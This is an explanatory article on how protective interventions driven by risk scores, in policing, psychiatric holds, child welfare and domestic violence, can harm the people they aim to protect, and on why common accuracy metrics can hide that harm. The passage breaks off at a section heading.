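# When protective AI interventions increase risk to the people they aim to protect

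## How a system meant to protect someone can put them in danger

Police forces, child protection agencies, refugee bodies and technology companies use software to identify people who may be in danger, so that someone can intervene before they are harmed. The intervention can be a police visit, an investigation, an alert to a relative or the removal of a child from home. Any of these may keep the person safe, but each can also leave them worse off than if nobody had acted. For example, an abuser may take revenge, or a record made to help someone may reach the people they fled. Criminologists call such harm iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment.

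Social service agencies increasingly use AI in cases of child abuse, partner violence and elder abuse, according to Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026). The article also reports that Iowa's health department joined with Google in February 2026 to develop an AI-based information system for child welfare cases.

Chicago's police used an algorithm to list people it rated likely to shoot someone or be shot. Matt Stroud's *Heat Listed* (The Verge, 2021) tells the story of one of them, Robert McDaniel. In mid-2013, two uniformed officers came to his door with a small group that included a social worker. McDaniel had been arrested for marijuana and street gambling but had nothing violent on his record. The visitors told him that he was more likely than 99.9 percent of the city's population to be involved in a shooting, as either the shooter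 or the victim. The social worker offered help with finding a job or mental health care, and the police told him they would be watching him.

McDaniel's neighbours saw the police arrive and leave without him, and some concluded that he had become an informer. He later let a German documentary crew film him, hoping to clear his name, but the filming revived the suspicion. Some time afterwards, a man in a passing car shot him in the knee. When McDaniel asked someone connected to the gunman why, the person said that a lot of people did not believe his story.

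This is McDaniel's own account. He could not remember the date, and The Verge could not confirm the shooting from police records, though his uncle vouched for him and he had the wounds. The film crew also makes the cause less clear. McDaniel says the visit started the rumour, but the crew also came before the shooting.

### From data to outcome

McDaniel's story follows a sequence that recurs wherever agencies act on predictions about people. It starts with data, in his case police records and his ties to known shooters and victims. Software, usually trained on past cases, turns the data into a *risk score*, a number or category that estimates how likely a harm is. A high score or a worried staff member produces a *flag*, a signal that a person may be in danger and that someone should consider acting. A human then decides whether to take a *protective action*, which in Chicago was the home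 visit. Other people's reactions to the action help shape the outcome. Finally, the episode leaves a record, which can become data for the next score.

McDaniel's record grew this way. He says officers began to hang around the shop where he worked, and one day they had the owner open a safe, found a little marijuana and charged him with possession. Police forecasting software typically learns from stops and arrests, so a visit that brings more police attention can help justify the next visit. Aislinn Conrad, the University of Iowa social work researcher whose study Iowa Now describes, has the same worry about child welfare. If earlier contact with social services counts as a sign of risk, agencies will keep watching the same families.

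The *protected person* is the one the flag is meant to keep safe. The *reported person* is the one suspected of causing the danger, such as a violent husband. Unusually, the Chicago list put McDaniel in both roles. A *second-order consequence* is a result of how people respond to a flag or an action. The rumour was a second-order consequence of the social worker's visit, whereas a job found through the social worker would have been a direct result.

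The usual terms for prediction errors work poorly when acting on a prediction can change the outcome. A *false positive* is a flag on someone who would have come to no harm if left alone. A *false negative* is the lack of a flag on someone who does come to harm. Both are easy to count for a weather forecast, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. But once an agency has acted on a flag, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A flagged person who stays safe may have been a false positive, or the intervention may have protected them. McDaniel believes that he was a false positive and that the flag itself brought on the shooting. An analyst who checked the list against later shootings would still count him as a correct prediction.

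Harm can reach the protected person by five routes:

- Retaliation: the reported person hurts the protected person because of the report or the action.
- Separation: the action splits a family, and someone loses the people who were caring for them.
- Exposure: information that an agency collected to protect someone reaches a person or government that may harm them.
- Deterrence from seeking help: people hide danger or avoid services because contact may set off an action they do not want.
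- Protection withheld after a low score: staff stand down, or never start, because the score suggested little danger.

McDaniel's case comes nearest to exposure, since the visit itself told the whole street that the police had an interest in him.

### Harm caused and harm not prevented

Harming someone is different from failing to protect them, though public debate often confuses the two. Chicago has an example of each. In 2016, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*, a group visited a juvenile with a high score, who did not answer the door and was shot in the leg within days. The list had identified someone in real danger, but the help never reached them. In McDaniel's case, if his account is right, the visit to him created a danger that had not existed before.

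Telling the two apart requires a comparison with what would have happened without the action, and the figures agencies release rarely include one. Christopher Mallette, a leader of the Chicago effort, said that 21 percent of the people the visitors managed to talk to had sought assistance, and that fewer than 9 percent had since been shot. Whether that second figure is good depends on how many of the same people would have been shot without the visits.

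A comparison by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that being on the list did not significantly reduce a person's chance of becoming a murder or shooting victim but did bring more surveillance, according to Statewatch, a civil liberties monitor. Social workers were supposed to reach people on the list before violence occurred, but *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago* (Morris, 2016) reports that the list instead helped police target them for arrest. The RAND researchers also found that officers had "no practical direction about what to do" with the people on it. The evidence therefore indicates that the early Chicago list as a whole failed to protect people and brought them unwanted police attention. It does not show that the list raised the average person's risk of being shot. Nor does it count against McDaniel's account, because a study of averages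 can easily miss a few people whom a visit endangered.

When staff withhold protection after a low score, it is harder to tell whether the software made someone worse off. Suppose an officer sees a woman's low score and sends her home. If the officer would have arranged protection without the score, the software made her worse off. If the officer would have sent her home anyway, the software merely failed to help, even though her injury may be identical. In these cases, the right comparison is with how staff made decisions before they had the software. A comparison with taking no action would miss the harm, because the woman would get no protection in either case.

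### What "AI" means here

The simplest of these tools is a weighted questionnaire. An officer or social worker ticks answers, each answer carries points, and the total puts the person being assessed in a category such as "medium risk". A statistical model works in much the same way but uses more data, and a computer sets the weights by fitting them to past cases. A language model can read free text, such as case notes or a conversation with a user, and produce a written judgement or write to someone about it.

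The harms described here usually come from the action taken on a score, and depend less on how sophisticated the system is. The Verge described the Chicago list as neither high-tech nor particularly predictive, but a better list would have led the same officers to the same door. McDaniel's score would not have started a rumour about him if it had stayed in a police database, and it might have done him no damage if it had led to a visit from a social worker alone, without uniformed officers. Exposure is the main exception, since a record can harm a person as soon as the wrong reader gets hold of it. Even an accurate score can lead to harm, because predicting a person's risk is different from predicting the effect of acting on it.

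Evidence about protective actions is therefore relevant to these systems even when no software was involved, and much of the best evidence comes from such cases.

### An early randomised warning

The oldest such evidence comes from the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, the first randomised experiment in criminology. Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, began planning it in 1935. He believed that a steady adult friend could keep a boy out of crime, and he wanted proof. Schools, welfare agencies, churches and the police recommended boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class districts of two Massachusetts cities. The organisers took "average" boys as well as "difficult" ones so that taking part would not mark a boy as a delinquent.

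The next steps resembled a modern risk system, but were done by hand. *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) describes how social workers interviewed the families and a committee gave each boy a delinquency-prediction score. Psychologists rated the boys on 142 variables, from physical health to acceptance of authority, and matched them into 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help. Wartime shortages cut the number of pairs to 253 in 1942, and when one boy left, his match left too.

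Counsellors visited the boys chosen for help twice a month on average, for about five and a half years. They tutored more than half of these boys in school subjects, arranged medical or psychiatric care for over 100, sent many to summer camp and worked on family problems. A coin toss had decided which boy in each pair got this help. The other boy gave information about himself and received no help. Because the committee had scored both boys in each pair, the experiment tests the help, not the accuracy of the scores.

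At first, there was no statistically significant difference between the helped boys and the others in court appearances or convictions for serious crimes. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) give the early counts in *Cohort Profile*, a history of the study by the team that now runs it. By 1948, 96 of the helped boys had appeared in court, compared with 92 of the others. By 1956, 107 had been convicted of a serious crime, compared with 95.

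Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, traced the men again in the 1970s, when they were in their forties. She expected to find that the help had worked after all, but the helped men had done worse. Among men with any conviction, the helped men were more likely to have two or more. They were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, to find their work unsatisfying, and to have died before 35. They had not done better on any measure. McCord was so surprised that she restarted the analysis.

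Using data from a second round of tracing, McCord (1981) combined the most serious results into one measure in *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*. She counted a man as having an undesirable outcome if he had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. Of the men who had been helped as boys, 42 percent had an undesirable outcome, compared with 32 percent of the others. Taken at face value, that is one more man with an undesirable outcome for every ten boys helped.

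The men were unaware of the harm. According to Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, they remembered their counsellors warmly, and some told McCord's assistants that they would have gone to prison without them. In *Cures That Harm*, McCord (2003) concluded that evaluations relying on clients' gratitude will miss harm, and that only a comparison group can reveal it.

McCord first attributed the harm to disillusionment, because the counsellors had raised the boys' expectations of life and then left without giving them the means to meet those expectations. She later favoured an explanation based on the summer camps, where boys spent long unstructured hours together and could encourage one another's misbehaviour. Much of the harm did appear among the boys who had gone to camp, and Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*,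 still regards the evidence as supporting this explanation. But the counsellors chose the campers rather than selecting them at random, and may have sent the boys already heading for trouble. The reported share of helped boys who went to camp also varies, from a quarter in McCord's 1978 paper to almost half in the summary of her 1981 chapter.

Neither explanation fits the five routes neatly. There was no abuser to retaliate, and no record reached the wrong person. The boys reacted to the help itself or to one another, and these reactions are also second-order consequences.

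The result is open to question. McCord's 1978 analysis did not compare the men pair by pair and lacked records for 26 of them, although her 1981 analysis did use pairs. More seriously, the criminologist Gottfredson, whom Welsh and colleagues cite, noted that the two groups differed only slightly at the start, but that the difference favoured the boys who got no help on 19 of 20 variables. Some of the later gap may therefore have been there from the beginning.

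In the latest follow-up, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) concluded that the earlier harm had not persisted, which weakens one part of the case. They searched death records to the end of 2017, by which time 446 of the 506 men had died. In the 235 pairs with complete records, 220 of the helped men and 210 of the others had died, a relative risk of 1.05 (95 percent confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11). But a count of deaths by the late eighties would show little, because nearly everyone has died by that age. The timing of deaths is more informative. The helped men died at a rate 18 percent higher, which fell just short of statistical significance. For deaths before age 40, the relative risk was 1.15, with an interval from 0.55 to 2.43, wide enough to include a large benefit or a doubling of early deaths.

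That search covered only deaths. In 2022 the team was still tracing convictions into old age, so McCord's comparison, made when the men were about 47, was the study's last published one for crime, drinking and mental illness.

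## Why acting on the highest risk can do harm

The organisers of the Cambridge-Somerville study could not have used even perfect delinquency scores to predict whether a counsellor would help a boy. Likewise, an agency that ranks people by risk cannot tell from the ranking whether its intervention would help them.

Over a fixed period, such as the next year, a person has a chance p0 of coming to harm if nobody acts and p1 if somebody does. The *effect of the action* is p0 minus p1. The action protects the person if this is positive and endangers them if it is negative. For example, a woman might have a 40 percent chance of injury if the police stay away and a 45 percent chance if they visit. She is at high risk, and a visit would increase that risk.

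At best, a risk score estimates p0. Usually the estimate is distorted, because agencies had already acted on many of the past cases the software learned from. If officers visited about half of the people in some category, more or less at random, the recorded rate of harm is about halfway between p0 and p1. If they visited everyone, the recorded rate is p1, and the records contain no information about p0. As a result, a group that a good programme has always protected looks safe on paper, and an agency that ends the visits for that reason will bring the danger back. A group harmed by the visits looks more dangerous than it would be if left alone, which seems to justify more visits.

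### Two groups of people

Suppose an agency is responsible for 500 people and can act on 200 of them. Group A has 300 people, each with a 0.20 chance of harm without the action and 0.10 with it. Group B has 200 people, each with a 0.30 chance without the action and 0.36 with it. Perhaps the people in B live with someone who reacts violently to official visits. The software can tell the groups apart and estimates p0 correctly for both.

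| What the agency does | Harmed in A | Harmed in B | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Acts on the 200 people at highest risk (all of B) | 60 | 72 | 132 |
| Acts on 200 people in A | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Acts on all 500, if it had the staff | 30 | 72 | 102 |

If the agency chooses by risk, it spends its whole effort on B, because 0.30 is higher than 0.20, and 12 more people come to harm than if it had done nothing. The same effort spent on A would prevent harm to 20 people. The agency should instead rank A and B by p0 minus p1, which is 0.10 in A and minus 0.06 in B. With a bigger budget, it should act on the other 100 people in A and still leave B alone, unless it finds a different action that works there.

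These numbers are invented, and it is as easy to invent numbers that favour choosing by risk. If the action cut everyone's chance of harm by a third, acting on 200 people in A would spare about 13 of them, while acting on B would spare 20. Doctors reason this way when they give cholesterol-lowering drugs to the patients most likely to have a heart attack, and for a drug it is often reasonable to assume the same proportional reduction for everyone. But a protective action works through other people, who can react to it. The violence that gives someone a high p0 may also make the reported person more likely to retaliate, in which case the people at highest risk may gain least from a visit, or be harmed by it. This has to be checked separately for each kind of action. Some child protection workers seem to weigh the likely benefit as well as the risk.

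### How doing harm can improve a score's record

To find out whether its software works, an agency will usually compare the scores with what happened. A popular measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which describes how well the scores separate people who come to harm from those who don't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the first group had a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the second, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

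Before the agency in the example acts, 60 of the 120 harmed people are in B, and 240 of the 380 unharmed people are in A. If one harmed and one unharmed person are picked at random, the chance that the harmed person is from B and the unharmed person is from A is 0.50 × 0.63, or about 0.32. The chance that both are from the same group is 0.50. These ties count half, so they add 0.25, and the AUC is about 0.57. After the agency has acted on everyone in B, 72 of the 132 harmed people are in B, and 240 of the 368 unharmed people are in A, which raises the AUC to about 0.60. By this measure the software has improved, although the only change is that 12 more people in B have come to harm.

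Suppose instead that the action had worked on B and had cut the chance of harm there from 0.30 to 0.20. The agency would have spared 20 people, but the AUC would have dropped to 0.50, no better than guessing. A manager who watched only the AUC would keep the harmful programme and scrap the good one. But a rise in the AUC does not always mean the programme is harmful. If the agency acted on 200 people in A instead, it would also spare 20 people, and the AUC would rise to 0.625.

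*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) works out when this happens, using mathematics backed by simulations, with no patient data. The result applies to a prediction model together with the rule for acting on its predictions. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on its predictions, and harmful if some group of patients ends up worse off than under the old way of deciding.

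In the paper's leading example, which is hypothetical, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because the side effects are unpleasant. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and gives the therapy only to patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who still receive it are those who gain little. The patients who lost it now die even sooner, which widens the survival gap between the groups and makes the model appear to predict very well.

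The proof needs a simple setting. There is one yes-or-no treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no fact about each patient, such as whether the tumour grows fast. Before the model arrives, either everybody gets the treatment or nobody does. Afterwards, patients get it if the predicted chance of the outcome is above some cut-off, and the cut-off leaves some patients with the treatment and some without. The mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions the treatment changes for only one group, so any change in the AUC must come from what happened to that group. Someone who knows the old policy can then work out whether the new one did good or harm:

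| Before the score | With the score | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the treatment | High-risk people get it | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Everybody gets it | Only high-risk people keep it | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody gets it | Low-risk people get it | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everybody gets it | Only low-risk people keep it | Harmful | Beneficial |

The agency that acts on group B belongs in the top row and the hospital in the bottom one. A rising AUC means harm in two of the rows and benefit in the other two, so it can't be interpreted without knowing what happened before the model was used. The conditions for harm don't include the model's accuracy on past data, so both excellent and poor models can lead to harmful policies. In the simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models occurred without extreme treatment effects, and some of them gained more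 than 0.1 in AUC.

Few protective agencies could use this table directly. It assumes that everybody or nobody got the action before the software was introduced, but agency staff typically acted on some people and not on others. Agencies' scores also draw on many facts at once. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave both complications to later work. Their warning still applies, and it matters in practice because they found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI centres on predictive performance. They recommend a trial that gives the model to some caregivers and not others, then compares their patients' outcomes.

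Another common check is calibration. A score is calibrated if, among the people it rates at 30 percent, about 30 percent come to harm. This check would detect a problem in the two-group example, where people rated at 30 percent now come to harm at a rate of 36 percent. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that in their setting a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if, for each group, the treatment stayed the same or made no difference on average. Years of steady calibration are therefore evidence that a tool meant to change what happens to people didn't do so, though a vendor might present them as proof that the tool is reliable.

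An agency could also respond to the alarm wrongly, by retraining the software on the new records. This raises the score for B to 0.36. The score is calibrated again, B looks more urgent than before, and the visits continue. From then on, checking scores against outcomes won't reveal the problem, because every new record comes from people the agency has already acted on.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how a similar loop could keep a mistake from being corrected. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10 percent. If patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant fall below that line, none of them gets the machine and their survival may worsen. Even if the machines later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital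 would never find out.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions that change what happens from those that change only how it comes about. In protective work, for example, a police visit prompted by a prediction might provoke a man to attack his wife when he would have attacked her anyway. The agency would have no way of telling this case from one in which he would not have attacked her without the visit.

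### Why nobody can count the people harmed

The argument so far has used group averages. For any one person, as in McDaniel's case, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A good experiment can still estimate the average effect, because random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups similar on average. But it doesn't show which people the action harmed, or even how many.

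Of 100 people in group B, all of whom the agency acts on, 30 would have come to harm without the action and 36 come to harm with it. If the 36 include all of the original 30, the action harmed six people and helped nobody. If the 36 include none of the original 30, the action harmed 36 people and saved 30. Both cases, and every case between them, produce the same data and the same "net effect" of six more people harmed.

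Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that this range is the most anyone can learn from such data, however large the experiment. Written in terms of p0 and p1, the share of people whom an action harms lies between these limits:

- at least p1 − p0, or zero if that is negative
- at most p1 or 1 − p0, whichever is smaller

The lower limit assumes that the people who would come to harm with the action overlap as much as possible with those who would come to harm without it, and the upper limit assumes that they overlap as little as possible. In group A, the limits are zero and 10 percent. So even the good policy of acting on 200 people in A, which spares 20 on balance, may have harmed as many as 20 people while saving 40.

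A favourable or zero average effect can therefore hide a lot of harm. In an example from Kallus, a quarter of people do well either way, a quarter do badly either way, a quarter gain from the change and a quarter are made worse off by it, so the average effect is zero.

More detail about people can narrow the range. If the agency had the staff to act on all 500 people, total harm would fall from 120 to 102. From those totals alone, an evaluator could not rule out that the action harmed nobody, but with separate totals for A and B, the evaluator would know that it harmed at least 12 people in B. The range narrows to a single number only in unusual cases. For example, if nobody in a group would have come to harm without the action, then the action must have harmed everyone in the group who came to harm.

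The limits also rest on assumptions, one of which fits protective work badly. Kallus assumes that acting on one person affects nobody else. A police visit to one sister may change the other's safety, and an evaluation that counts only the people visited will leave out that effect.

### Psychiatric patients in Allegheny County

Some of the strongest evidence that a protective action can increase the danger it is meant to reduce comes from *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a study of involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Doctors made the decisions without a risk score, so the findings are evidence about human judgement and the action that followed it, not about software.

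In Pennsylvania, an emergency department doctor can have someone held in a psychiatric hospital for up to five days if the doctor judges that mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others. A court can extend the stay. Relatives start about half of these cases and the police nearly a quarter. The study covered 16,630 people aged 18 to 64 who had their first evaluation between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Doctors hospitalised 78 percent of them and almost always referred the rest to voluntary outpatient care, so the study compares hospitalisation with that referral.

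A simple comparison of hospitalised and released patients shows no significant difference in later deaths or violent charges. This is weak evidence about the effect of hospitalisation, because doctors try to hospitalise the patients in most danger. Hospitalisation could be helping these patients a great deal, or hurting them, and the two groups could still have similar outcomes.

The researchers therefore compared patients according to which doctor they happened to get. Patients must be evaluated within two hours of arrival, and a doctor who finishes one case takes the most urgent one waiting, so which doctor on a shift sees which patient is close to chance. Doctors vary widely in how many of the people they evaluate they hospitalise, from 64 percent near the lenient end (the 5th percentile) to 93 percent near the strict end (the 95th). For each patient, the researchers measured the doctor's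 strictness from that doctor's other cases, after allowing for the hospital and the shift.

The estimate then takes three steps. First, a patient whose doctor is 10 percentage points stricter is about 8.3 points more likely to go to hospital. Second, the same patient is about 0.21 points more likely to face a violent charge within three months, and about 0.08 points more likely to die by suicide or overdose. Third, if strict doctors affect patients only by hospitalising more of them, the extra hospital stays must account for those extra charges and deaths. Dividing the second step by the first gives the effect of a stay, which is 2.6 points for violent charges and 1.0 point for deaths. (One sentence in the paper attributes the full 2.6 points to a doctor who is 10 points stricter, but its table of results shows that this is a slip.)

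These figures apply to *borderline cases*, patients whom some of the doctors would hospitalise and others would release. They made up about 43 percent of all patients. Hospitalisation raised the share of them who died by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1 percent to 2.1 percent, and the share charged with violent crimes from 3.3 percent to 5.9 percent. The published standard errors imply that the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points for deaths, and from 0.4 to 4.8 points for charges.

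So for these patients p0 is 1.1 percent and p1 is 2.1 percent, if the estimates are right. Under the limits from Kallus, between 10 and 21 of every 1,000 borderline patients in hospital died because of the stay, and it saved between 0 and 11. The stay may have saved some patients even though it was harmful on average.

A hospital stay may cause these harms by disrupting patients' lives, and Emanuel and colleagues found signs of such disruption. In the quarter after the evaluation, hospitalised borderline patients earned $1,128 less than they otherwise would have. They also appeared more likely to turn up in a homeless shelter for the first time in at least a year, though this result was statistically weaker. Second-order consequences may include an employer treating several days of unexplained absence as quitting, or relatives not wanting the patient back. More outpatient care afterwards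 might have made up for the disruption, but the stays did not lead to it. The researchers also considered whether patients lost their tolerance for drugs in hospital and then overdosed, but the evidence did not favour that explanation, which would not easily account for the violent charges either.

### The dispute over the study

The writer Freddie deBoer called for the paper's retraction in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. Pim Welle, who co-wrote the paper and is the county's chief data scientist for human services, replied in *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, an interview by the psychiatrist Awais Aftab.

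The study compares borderline patients who went to hospital with borderline patients who didn't, and which of the two happened depended on the doctor they got. DeBoer misunderstands this comparison when he objects that the worse outcomes could be explained by serious mental illness, which is much more common among hospitalised patients than among released ones. That could explain the outcomes if the study had compared all hospitalised patients with all released ones.

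That answer works only if doctors get their patients by chance, which DeBoer doubts. Strict doctors may work the shifts when the most troubled patients come in, a nurse may steer a case, and a doctor may time a lunch break to avoid one. Comparing doctors within the same shift addresses the first problem. For the other two, the researchers checked whether stricter doctors got different patients, looking at age, sex, the reason for the referral and previous use of services. Together, these facts did not predict how strict a patient's doctor would be. One of them, a previous violent charge, was weakly related to strictness on its own. The researchers attributed this to chance because they tested many facts at once, and their main estimates adjust for it. Stricter doctors' patients may still have differed in ways nobody recorded, such as how agitated they were that evening.

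A harder objection to answer is that doctors may affect patients in ways other than hospitalising them. A strict doctor might also give different advice or write different notes, and the third step of the calculation would then count the effects of those differences as effects of hospitalisation. Emanuel and colleagues reply that a separate team treats the patient in hospital, and that patients with a strict emergency doctor were no more likely to have a court extend their stay. They accept that no test can prove the assumption that doctors affect patients only through the decision to hospitalise. Their reply is also less convincing for patients who went home, because the emergency doctor's advice may have been the only care they got that week. If the assumption is wrong, the study still shows that patients fared worse with stricter doctors, but not that hospitalisation was the reason.

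The method also requires strict doctors to be strict with every type of patient. DeBoer suggests that one doctor may worry most about suicide and another about aggression, so that each would hospitalise patients the other would release. In the interview with Aftab, Welle says that doctors' tendencies are fairly constant across types of patient and that the correlation is high. The paper's figures are more modest. When the researchers plotted each doctor's strictness with one type of patient against their strictness with another, the slopes were all positive but ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4. Small numbers of cases per doctor would lower those slopes, so the real consistency is probably greater. The researchers also addressed deBoer's example fairly directly by recalculating their results with separate measures of strictness for patients who had attempted suicide and those who had not, and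 the results were similar.

Finally, deaths and violent charges are rare, and deBoer argues that there are too few to support such a strong claim. Welle replies that results from too small a sample would not have been statistically significant, but this only partly answers the objection. A significant result is less likely to be a fluke, but when a study has limited data, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. It is safer to conclude that hospitalisation probably made things worse for borderline patients than that it doubled their risk of death.

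The study offers no evidence about people whom every doctor would hospitalise, and Welle thinks a stay may help them a good deal. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"* warns against concluding that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good. The findings also don't cover children, people aged 65 and over, repeat evaluations or voluntary patients. Results may also differ elsewhere. Doctors in Allegheny County hospitalise an unusually large share of the people they evaluate, perhaps in part because of a 2012 shooting by a former patient at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital. In a county with stricter standards for admission, borderline patients would be in greater danger to begin with, and hospital might help them.

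Doctors have a personal incentive to hospitalise patients when in doubt. Aftab (2025) writes in *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* that a doctor who releases a patient may be sued if the patient then dies, but faces no penalty for hospitalising a patient who loses a job and a home and dies three months later. Aftab at first felt sure that some hidden difference between patients explained the results, but accepted them after studying the methods. He advises releasing a patient whenever reasonable clinicians would disagree about what to do. An agency that uses risk scores can face the same pressure to act, since a high score on file makes a failure to act look negligent, while harm caused by acting may go unnoticed.

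Emanuel and colleagues tried to find out whether a risk score could identify the borderline patients whom hospitalisation helps. They built a model that predicted each person's chance of a violent charge or of death by suicide or overdose, then estimated the effect of hospitalisation at each level of predicted risk. The results were too noisy to use. In reply to a reader of *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, they explained that their data predicted risk poorly and that they had too few cases to compare risk levels. It therefore remains unknown whether hospitalisation helps or harms the patients with the highest scores.

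## Retaliation after the authorities step in

The hospital stays in Allegheny County seem to have hurt patients whose cases were borderline by disrupting their lives, a harm nobody had to intend. In partner violence, the reported person often lives with the protected person and may retaliate against her. (Most victims in these studies are women abused by men, so this section calls the victim "she" and the abuser "he".) Almost all the evidence concerns what police, prosecutors and courts did, mostly without risk software, rather than the software itself.

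### How a report can lead to an attack

Suppose a clinic's software flags a patient as a likely victim of partner violence, and a nurse tells the police. Officers question the husband at home, find no grounds for an arrest and leave. He now knows that someone has reported him. If the neighbours have heard nothing and his wife saw a doctor that morning, he can guess who it was. He still lives with her, and he has a motive to hurt her, either to punish her or to regain control by making sure she never tells anyone again.

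Retaliation requires every step in this sequence. If the nurse had spoken to the wife alone and called nobody, the husband would have learned nothing. If the officers had arrested him, he would have lost access to her for a while, though he would have been angrier when he came back. He may also guess wrong and beat his wife for a call that a neighbour made.

Dugan, Nagin and Rosenfeld (2003), in *Exposure Reduction or Retaliation?*, relate the last two links to older theories of crime. According to control theories, people are violent when they have the opportunity. According to strain theories, they are violent when something frustrates or threatens them. A protective action can reduce a man's opportunity while increasing his motive, and if the motive is strong enough, he may need only a few minutes of contact to become violent.

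Retaliation is hard to recognise in any single case, because many abusers would have been violent again anyway. *Deterrence or Backlash?* (Amaral, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent of emergency calls about domestic violence in the West Midlands of England were followed by another call from the same address within a year. Dugan and colleagues cite an experiment in Indianapolis in which more than a quarter of men facing prosecution offended again before their trial. Some of them were probably taking revenge, but the figure alone doesn't show how many.

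### Why separation is a dangerous time

Many protective actions separate a couple, such as when a court orders the man to stay away, a shelter takes the woman in, or the police remove him. Dugan and colleagues cite four earlier works as evidence that an abuser is most likely to kill his partner while she is leaving. At that point he is losing control over her, and if they share children or property, they will probably still have to meet.

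The researchers' own data fit this only loosely. In cities where divorce became more common, more people were killed by a current or former spouse. The researchers had expected divorce to reduce such killings by getting people out of violent marriages. But we can learn little from a city's divorce rate about when a particular woman left or whether she was killed because she left.

In a British survey that Amaral and colleagues cite, however, violence stopped for 63 percent of the women who left an abusive partner. Both findings can be true, since leaving may free most women while putting a minority in extreme danger. Some of that danger may also come before the separation, because a woman may leave when the violence is already getting worse. The evidence is therefore a poor reason to advise women to stay, and a better reason to make sure that an agency which prompts a separation can protect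 the woman while it happens.

### Less contact or more anger

Dugan and colleagues wanted to know whether protective resources save lives by keeping people away from violent partners or cause deaths by provoking those partners. They call the first effect "exposure reduction", where "exposure" means contact with a violent partner rather than information reaching the wrong person.

Researchers counted killings by partners in 48 of the 50 largest US cities from 1976 to 1996, and asked local agencies when they had adopted each policy or service. They ran separate analyses for 12 groups of victims, defined by sex, race and whether the victim and killer were married. The analyses adjusted for other homicides in the city, among other factors. A notorious killing can prompt a new policy, which would make the policy look harmful. To avoid this, the researchers compared each year's killings with the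 policies in place the year before.

With 15 factors and 12 groups, there were 180 possible links, of which 37 passed strict statistical checks. In 24 of these, more of the factor that should reduce contact went with fewer killings, and in 13 it went with more. That seems to favour exposure reduction. But 16 of the 24 concern marriage, divorce, education or welfare payments. For laws, policing, prosecution and victim services alone, the score is eight to eight. Five on each side concern the killing of women:

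| Resource | Women concerned | Killings, per step on the measure |
|---|---|---|
| State law requiring arrest for breaking a protection order | Married | 22 percent fewer |
| State law allowing arrest for this without a warrant | Unmarried, white | 41 percent fewer |
| Police policies favouring arrest | Unmarried | 14 percent fewer |
| Police policies favouring arrest | Unmarried, African American | 17 percent fewer |
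| Legal advocacy for victims | Married, white | 18 percent fewer |
| Prosecutors willing to take cases of broken protection orders | Married, white | 95 percent more |
| Prosecutors willing to take cases of broken protection orders | Unmarried, white | 39 percent more |
| More kinds of penalty for breaking an order | Unmarried | 32 percent more |
| Laws on no-contact orders and child custody | Unmarried | 13 percent more |
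| Police domestic violence units and training | Unmarried, African American | 36 percent more |

A protection order is a court order that forbids someone to abuse another person, and sometimes to have any contact with them. The pattern in the table makes some sense, because an arrest takes a man away for at least some hours, whereas a prosecutor's decision to take the case may enrage him while he is still free. Dugan and colleagues conclude that in severely violent relationships, a small reduction in contact, or an unkept promise of one, can be worse than no reduction at all.

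The retaliation explanation was fitted to the results afterwards, and it fits some of them badly. No-contact orders are the most direct attempt to keep a couple apart, yet laws providing for them were associated with more killings of unmarried women. The other three harmful results concern men killed by their girlfriends, which are hard to explain as an abuser's revenge on the woman who reported him. Several of the harmful results also held only in the later years. Nobody knows whether the women who died had ever obtained an order or called a prosecutor. The FBI's homicide data had no category for former boyfriends, so the study missed many of the killings that follow a break-up, when retaliation seems most likely. The study makes retaliation plausible but can't show how often it happens.

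### Do mandatory arrest laws cause killings?

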